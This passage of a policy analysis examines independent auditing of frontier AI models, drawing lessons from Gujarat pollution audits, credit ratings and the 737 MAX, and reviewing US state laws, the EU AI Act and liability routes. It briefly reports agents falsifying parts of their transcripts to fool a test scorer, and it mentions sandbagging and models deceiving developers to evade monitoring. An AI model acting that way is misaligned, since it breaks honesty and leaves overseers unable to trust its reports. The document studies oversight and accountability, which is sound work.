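The best evidence on those incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtiest industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. On paper the system had serious safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify dishonest auditors.

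The audits were still unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Industry asked a court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator wasn't following up on the audits.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, as reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, randomly assigning 233 to the new system for two years and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

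| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
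| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% (19% in independent checks) | 39% (14% in independent checks) |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants, so they couldn't win business from them by being lenient.

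Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent checks found that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

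The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This estimate is less certain than the one for honesty, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits didn't rise significantly.

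The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or power to roughly one plant in ten. Honest AI audits would also do little good if nobody acted on them.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The pollution auditors reported rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized that part. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have a say.

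Rechecking is the hardest part to copy in AI. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large gap between their readings was evidence against the auditor. Two teams that disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon have no agreed instrument to settle the question, and even if they agree that it couldn't, both may have missed the same ability. Random matching is also harder in AI, which has a handful of frontier developers and few groups that can run a serious biology test, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms.

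Testing the auditors may be a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Accrediting bodies could run similar positive controls by giving auditors a model they know is dangerous, or a monitoring system with a planted flaw, and recording who finds the problem. This would expose lazy or incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't show whether auditors could find a danger that the accrediting body hadn't thought of.

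### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that when an agency employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank took it to a more accommodating competitor. An agency that refused to give the top grade lost business immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating was years away.

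Duflo and colleagues summarize two studies of how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose.

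The first study suggests that AI audits could include an easy precaution, in which the testers record their own conclusion before anyone responsible for the client relationship edits the report.

In some respects AI auditing is in a weaker position than credit rating was. Rating agencies graded large numbers of securities, and defaults eventually revealed which grades were wrong. AI evaluators assess a few models a year and may never learn that they missed something. An evaluator that has a dispute with a developer may also lose access to its unreleased models, and then it can't evaluate them for anyone. On the other hand, many AI evaluators are nonprofits with a reputation for safety work to protect, and they have less to gain from a lenient verdict than a rating agency had.

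Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Boeing wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. The 737 MAX shows how weak that outside check can become. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about that system.

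The aviation regulator had the legal power to refuse approval, but it depended on the manufacturer for information. That dependence was the problem here, rather than a choice between competing auditors. AI evaluators depend on developers in much the same way when they work from transcripts that the developer selects. The comparison fails after the wrong approval, because two similar crashes within five months made the planes' danger obvious, and regulators grounded them. A wrongly cleared AI model may cause no visible accident for a long time, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall it.

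### Seven remedies and the evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which called on every frontier developer to embed evaluators under five conditions: independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. Several signatories lead evaluation groups, so they have both expertise and an interest in the terms.

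| Remedy | What it would fix | Main difficulty in AI | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor | Few groups have the skills for each kind of test | Several evaluators per developer, but no rule on who chooses them |
| Pooled funding | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the client | The developer still controls access | Funding that evaluators can trust to continue after an unflattering report |
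| Repeat checks | Auditors who skip work risk exposure | Nobody has a true answer to compare with | Publication of methods and evidence, but no systematic rechecks |
| Rotation | Auditor and client don't grow too close | Each new auditor has to learn a complicated system | Nothing |
| Publication rights | Developers can't bury bad findings | Some evidence is dangerous to publish | Full editorial control, with narrow and time-limited redactions |
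| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors can't take part | Accredited auditors can still be lenient, as in Gujarat | Relevant expertise, and conditions that somebody eventually enforces |
| Auditor liability | Careless auditing costs the auditor money | A small nonprofit could never pay for a catastrophe | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but no liability for careless work |

The letter is strongest on access and publication, and OpenAI's November agreements fall short of it on both. The letter would allow redactions only for interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, which is hard to reconcile with the blanket ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models.

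It is weaker on who picks the auditor. The signatories want to forbid payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, but a developer that pays a flat fee could still hire somebody else the next year if it dislikes the report. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason to be lenient, despite a three-year limit on working for the same plant. Requiring several evaluators helps, because a developer would have to find several lenient ones. An independent body that assigned at least one of them would help more.

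METR has already avoided much of the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies it evaluates. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. Donations provide most of its funding, including about $17 million from a philanthropic project described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Barnes said in a forum post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR's website says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies, so the rule seems to have become stricter.

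Donors can't give METR access to unreleased models, though. Barnes lists free model access from developers, sometimes for research unconnected to any evaluation, among METR's conflicts of interest. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR also receives computing credits from the developers it works with. A developer unhappy with METR could withdraw both without affecting METR's budget.

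Commercial evaluators face an additional conflict of interest. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Security companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan would find this hard to meet if a developer they test also buys their other services. Outsiders should likewise ask who pays for Apollo's work and whether Apollo sells OpenAI anything else. Developers can also shape the field earlier, by paying for tests to be created. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* describes one such offer.

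Paying evaluators from a shared fund would weaken these ties. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should do this, and Anthropic has also endorsed the idea. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator. But if developers can choose the evaluator, evaluators still have a reason to be agreeable, even when the shared fund pays them.

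### Should private verifiers compete for licenses?

Fathom, a nonprofit that Freedman runs, has the most developed proposal for a market in AI audits. Under its plan, the government would define the outcomes that AI systems must meet and license private "independent verification organizations" to check whether they do. The verifiers would design and run their own tests. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create such verifiers, and California has passed statutes on them. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI companies.

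Hadfield and Freedman argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to test AI models, while companies lack the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. They propose leaving the technical work to private experts and letting elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable. They expect competition to keep the experts inventive and the threat of losing a license to keep them honest.

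Scholl thinks this separation is fanciful. Vaccines are safe, he writes, but they have still become a political issue. He also expects verifiers to compete on speed and price, since a developer that needs a certificate has little reason to pay for a stricter one. Government approval may not prevent this, since rating agencies had it too. Revoking a license is a drastic penalty that governments may hesitate to impose if only a few verifiers exist. Scholl says governments have already deliberately kept large accounting firms alive, and that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

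Hadfield and Freedman's division of labor also fails in ordinary cases. Deciding whether a model that helps a few gifted novices has reached a threshold takes both technical and political judgment. A government could reduce the problem by writing precise thresholds. If it leaves them vague, the verifiers will make political choices, and their clients will prefer lenient verifiers.

Fathom has partly accepted the point about competition. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, and that a competitive marketplace is better suited to voluntary checks on lesser harms. This is a large concession, because dangerous-capability ratings are about catastrophic risks.

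Scholl rejects random assignment as a way to fix the market, because verifiers that can't win clients by being better would have no reason to innovate. The Gujarat trial suggests that pay tied to accuracy could give them one. Its auditors couldn't compete for plants, but in the second year the more accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. A licensing body could go further and assign more work to verifiers that find planted flaws. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, provided someone can measure it. If nobody can, Scholl's prediction is more likely, because developers can always compare speed and price.

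### Government testing

A government could run the tests itself. Its evaluators wouldn't need the developer's fees, and some of them could work with classified information. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, and Hatheway notes that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Evaluators who depend on these agreements also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

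Staffing is harder to solve. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match. Governments would struggle to match it too. In a separate part of the Gujarat research, recently retired staff of the regulator helped double inspections from two to four per plant each year. A preliminary analysis by 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations, found that inspectors cited those plants for more violations. AI agencies have no comparable supply of retired experts, though they could borrow people from industry if they kept them away from their former employers' models.

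Government testers also answer to politicians. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) describes how the Trump administration suggested a federal scheme to block the release of unsafe models, then quickly backtracked. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it on classified networks. An agency under political pressure could clear a favored company's model too easily, or hold back a rival's for no good reason.

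A small public team could be more useful rechecking private audits than serving as the main tester. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, but auditors knew that any visit might be rechecked. Government evaluators could likewise redo a random share of private audits, using prompts and tools they chose themselves, and publish how often they disagreed. They would need a legal right to examine the model, because a developer could otherwise refuse the rechecks most likely to expose problems.

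## What do current laws require, and would they punish a wrong classification?

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to retest a frontier model, but no US state has given its officials that right. The state laws rely on developers to write their own safety rules, follow them and describe the results truthfully.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York settled the final text of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to frontier developers, defined as those that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue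 exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors, *SB 813* (text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (official summary on CalMatters, 2026).

| Law | Who is covered | What they must test or publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | A safety framework, which the developer must follow; a report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments | 15 days after discovery | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
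| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but the framework must go into detail | 72 hours | Attorney General; a new state office collects reports and writes rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much the same, plus an outside audit every year | 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
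| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Their qualifications and methods; a yearly report | None | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts the AI audits it covers | Registration details; a signed report for the audited company | None | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | Removal from the registry | January 1, 2029 |
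| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ operations | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests; assessment and reduction of systemic risks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2, 2025; fines: August 2, 2026 |

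All three state safety laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Is a false negative itself a breach?

The state laws do not punish a wrong classification in itself, because none of them sets a capability threshold or requires a developer to classify its models correctly. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or fails to follow its own framework. New York's law covers the same violations, and Illinois's adds failing to get an audit.

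A developer can still be penalized for a false negative if the release violates its framework, which depends on the framework's wording. If the framework requires strong safeguards for any model that *has reached* a threshold, releasing a model wrongly rated below that threshold without them is a violation. This is true even if the mistake was honest, because SB 53 has no good-faith exception for violating a framework. If the framework requires safeguards only for models that the company *determines* have reached the threshold, the same release is not a violation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to the second kind, since its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model lacks High capability when its test scores stay low. Developers write their own frameworks, and their lawyers would prefer the second wording.

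A misapplied threshold is easier to penalize, because the developer already has the evidence and has broken its own rules. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex was of this kind. But if a rule is ambiguous, the developer can argue that it followed the rule as it understood it.

The developer may also have made a false statement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts any that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A developer that used the best methods of the day can therefore wrongly call its model safe without owing a penalty. One that sincerely believed its results but had tested a copy of the model that refused most questions would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. The exception is roughly right to protect honest errors but not careless ones.

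This ban penalizes careless testing only through the developer's statements, so a vague system card carries less legal risk than a clear one based on the same bad tests. Developers must summarize their assessments and the results, but the laws don't require them to report refusal rates, numbers of trials or human baselines, which outsiders would need to judge whether a claim was reasonable.

The definition of catastrophic risk gives developers another defense. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must be a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. If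 nobody could have foreseen a model's ability, its developer could argue that the model never posed a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The definition is otherwise fairly broad. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is limited to harms on the scale of thousands of casualties, so a model could fall below every threshold in it and still pose a catastrophic risk under state law.

### How the state laws became weaker

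California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. Other changes added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from whistleblower protection, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

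New York made similar cuts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment reduced the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act doesn't. Under that prohibition, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had carefully followed its framework.

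Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 makes a safeguard binding if the developer's framework promises it. But many frameworks promise only to "consider" major steps such as a pause, so SB 53 would not require those developers to take them.

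The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The Attorney General could seek more by treating each misleading statement or each underprotected model as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. A public finding that a developer had misled people about a weapons risk might cost it more in lost customers than the fine would.

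### What happens when the developer discovers the mistake?

A developer that discovers a false negative doesn't have to report it as an incident. The laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, causing death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.

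If a developer learns in private that its released model can guide a novice through making a weapon, none of the three laws sets a deadline for telling the state. The discovery doesn't count as an incident until somebody gets hurt. The developer may still have to act under its own framework, and it can't truthfully repeat its old claim about the model.

The attack on Hugging Face also fits the definition badly. Nobody has reported deaths or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but apparently to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI could argue that this wasn't deception aimed at its controls, but a critic could answer that the scorer and the transcripts were part of how OpenAI monitored its agents. ExploitGym was at least not designed to bring out deception.

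New York could close part of this gap without a new statute. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could require developers to report within days whenever they raise a model's rating or receive credible evidence that a rating is too low. Those reports would give the public a first count of confirmed false negatives.

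Models that stay inside the company get even less public scrutiny, because the laws require a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while New York and Illinois have to agree to the change. An official who reads the summaries might notice a doubtful rating, but the laws don't require anyone to check it against the test logs.

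### What will the Illinois auditors check?

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

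The audit mainly checks compliance. It should catch a developer that skipped a promised test or gave nobody the authority to stop a release. The act doesn't require the auditor to rerun biology tests or decide whether a rating was right. But the audited requirements include the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence behind a "below the threshold" claim and report a deviation if that evidence was plainly inadequate. A cautious auditor could skip this step and still produce a report with every required part.

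The independence rules help somewhat. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, can replace it every year and faces no random rechecks, much like the plants under Gujarat's old system. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release.

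California's two new laws regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," covering their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and procedures for suspending them. Under the act, using these organizations is explicitly voluntary for developers. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

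AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can give a developer a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

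### Which employees does the law protect?

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An employee who claims retaliation must first show that reporting contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway.

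If the danger is serious enough, SB 53 can protect an employee who reports it to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who told METR about a badly run test could not rely on SB 53 for that conversation, though other laws might apply.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Illinois has similar rules. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so as written it is broader than California's protection, though a court might interpret it more narrowly. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower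 section.

### The EU's stronger duties

The AI Act comes closest to making a wrong classification unlawful in itself. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and mitigate the risks they could pose across the EU. A developer could follow its own framework perfectly and still break EU law because its tests were out of date or it had left a serious risk in place.

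The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part that deals with dangerous models. Several of that chapter's commitments address false negatives directly:

- **Safety margins.** When a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers may get around.
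- **Elicitation.** Evaluators have to reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including through sandbagging, and match the effort that likely attackers could make.
- **Outside evaluation.** Qualified independent evaluators must test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searched properly and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer has to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.
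- **Updates.** The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and must revise it when there are reasonable grounds to think its safety argument no longer holds.

The first commitment makes the margin *g* close to a legal expectation, but the Code doesn't specify its size. A developer that chose a tiny margin would have to persuade the AI Office that it was appropriate. The exception for similarly safe models could also repeat an earlier mistake, since a predecessor whose risk was underrated would make its successor look safe.

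Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer that took care but made an honest error should therefore escape a fine, much as it would in California. A careless developer could be fined for the bad evaluation itself, regardless of what it had published. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million.

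Without imposing a fine, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and refusing them access is a separate offense. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After an honest error, these powers matter more than fines. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know what it will count as negligence.

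### One honest mistake under three laws

Suppose a large developer releases a model in March 2028 and rates it below its threshold for biological weapons. Its evaluators tested a helpful-only version, ran enough trials to support the rating, and published the limits of their tests. In September, a researcher invents a prompting method that lets novices get serious help with a weapon, but nobody has been hurt.

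**California.** The original statement was false, but SB 53 exempts it because it was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer also followed its framework, which requires safeguards for models that the company determines are dangerous. It has no critical safety incident to report, so it owes no penalty. If the developer promised in its framework to reassess models when elicitation improves, and it ignores the researcher, it violates the framework and could owe up to $1 million. A new claim that the model is safe would probably fall outside the good-faith exception.

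**Illinois.** The March release leads to the same result. The yearly auditor would probably find that the developer substantially complied, and might recommend testing more prompting methods. If the developer ignored the new evidence, the auditor would have a good chance of finding the researcher's message and seeing that no reassessment followed, and the published report could expose the failure. This is an advantage over California, where the Attorney General might never hear about the message.

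In the EU, the Commission would ask whether the developer's methods were state of the art in March and whether its margin was reasonable. If both were true, the Commission would find no negligence and impose no fine. In September, though, the developer would have to revise its report and reduce the risk. If it refused, the Commission could order it to do so or take the model off the market.

If the developer had tested a copy that refused most questions, California and Illinois could penalize the developer's unreasonable statement, and the EU could also penalize the inadequate evaluation. If an attacker had used the model to kill 60 people before anyone discovered the method, the state reporting deadlines would probably apply, but the honest error would still carry no penalty under California or Illinois law. None of the three state safety laws gives victims a right to sue, and the New York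 and Illinois laws state this expressly. Victims would have to rely on general law.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

No federal statute requires developers to test frontier models before release, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation still depends on voluntary agreements.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require independent audits, published reports on models and disclosure of safety incidents. An independent organization would have to determine that a company's protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is a stronger test than compliance with the company's own framework. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Jefferson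 Public Radio reported in early October 2026 that Representative Ted Lieu had called for a committee vote in September, so the bill was still a long way from becoming law.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that the order threatened states' federal broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the three safety laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires independent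 audits.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review says the accord has four layers of control, under which each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure identified problems get fixed.

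The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding." It contains no penalties, no standards for auditors and no duty to publish their findings. A company could clear a dangerous model, receive a critical audit and keep the audit private without breaking the Accord. It could still face a penalty under state law if it falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about a developer's management of catastrophic risk.

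California may soon require more. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and set standards for an adequate audit. A requirement modeled on OpenAI's current agreements would leave biology and cybersecurity ratings unchecked. For evaluators to catch a false negative in those ratings, the legislature would have to give them the right to retest the ratings and publish any disagreement.

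## Can courts make developers pay for inadequate safeguards?

In the United States, people harmed by a wrongly cleared model have to seek compensation under older, general law, which offers four main routes.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Main obstacle for a wrongly cleared model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and caused the harm by doing so | An honest error isn't negligent |
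| Product liability | The product had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, and this caused the injury | It fits badly when the developer never supplied the model to anyone |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interfered with the safety or rights of a considerable number of people | Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches beyond its traditional uses |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | The developer broke another law, acted unfairly, or was likely to mislead people | A developer that openly published the limits of its tests may have misled nobody |

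A negligence case would depend mostly on whether the developer's testing was reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the US judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose three more weeks of testing would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point. The testing would reduce expected harm by $20 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's formula. Courts rarely have such precise numbers and usually rely on experts to explain what a competent developer would have done.

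Negligence law also leaves some victims without compensation. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses from the gas company. The same rule could prevent a shop from recovering a week's sales lost because an AI agent took down its payment provider.

Product liability is more favorable to the plaintiff on design. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, the plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury. The developer, which holds the test logs, then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A failure-to-warn claim is narrower because it covers only risks that the developer knew or could have known about with the best science of the day. A developer would have a good defense to that claim if it missed a capability that nobody could have found at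 the time.

Plaintiffs are already testing these theories in several private suits over chatbots. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff sues over a death and pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another case, in which a woman argues that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. Both cases could help settle whether courts treat a chatbot as a product, though neither involves a weapon or a cyberattack. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the company Character.AI go ahead.

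### Test records can help either side

A developer accused of negligence would want to show the jury its evaluation record. If it tested a helpful-only version of the model, brought in outside testers and delayed the launch when a result looked bad, that record is its best evidence of care. The plaintiff would want the same record, because it shows what the developer knew and when. A memo warning that a model might be close to a biology threshold makes a later biological attack look foreseeable. Foreseeability matters a great deal when a criminal misuses the model, because the developer can otherwise argue that the criminal's act, not its own carelessness, caused the harm.

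Holding developers liable for ignoring bad test results could tempt them to test less or write less down. Ignorance isn't a complete defense, since a court can ask what the developer should have known. But a plaintiff will find it much easier to prove that a developer ignored a bad result than to prove what a test the developer never ran would have found. Courts could reduce the temptation by treating failure to run a standard test as careless in itself.

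Public warnings are weaker evidence than test records because a prediction about AI in general doesn't show that a particular model was dangerous or that a particular test was bad. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking for a court order but no money. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) uses the companies' own statements against them, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly."

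Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that new models could arrive so quickly that it may lack time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If Anthropic later releases a model after rushed testing, a plaintiff will quote that statement. But companies have to disclose material risks to investors, so treating every disclosure as an admission of fault would penalize them for being candid.

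In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because otherwise companies would hesitate to fix things. Under this rule, plaintiffs shouldn't be able to use OpenAI's stronger monitoring since July to prove negligence. The rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, and a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't cover a report explaining what went wrong, such as the detailed one OpenAI published on the Hugging Face attack.

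### California's case against OpenAI

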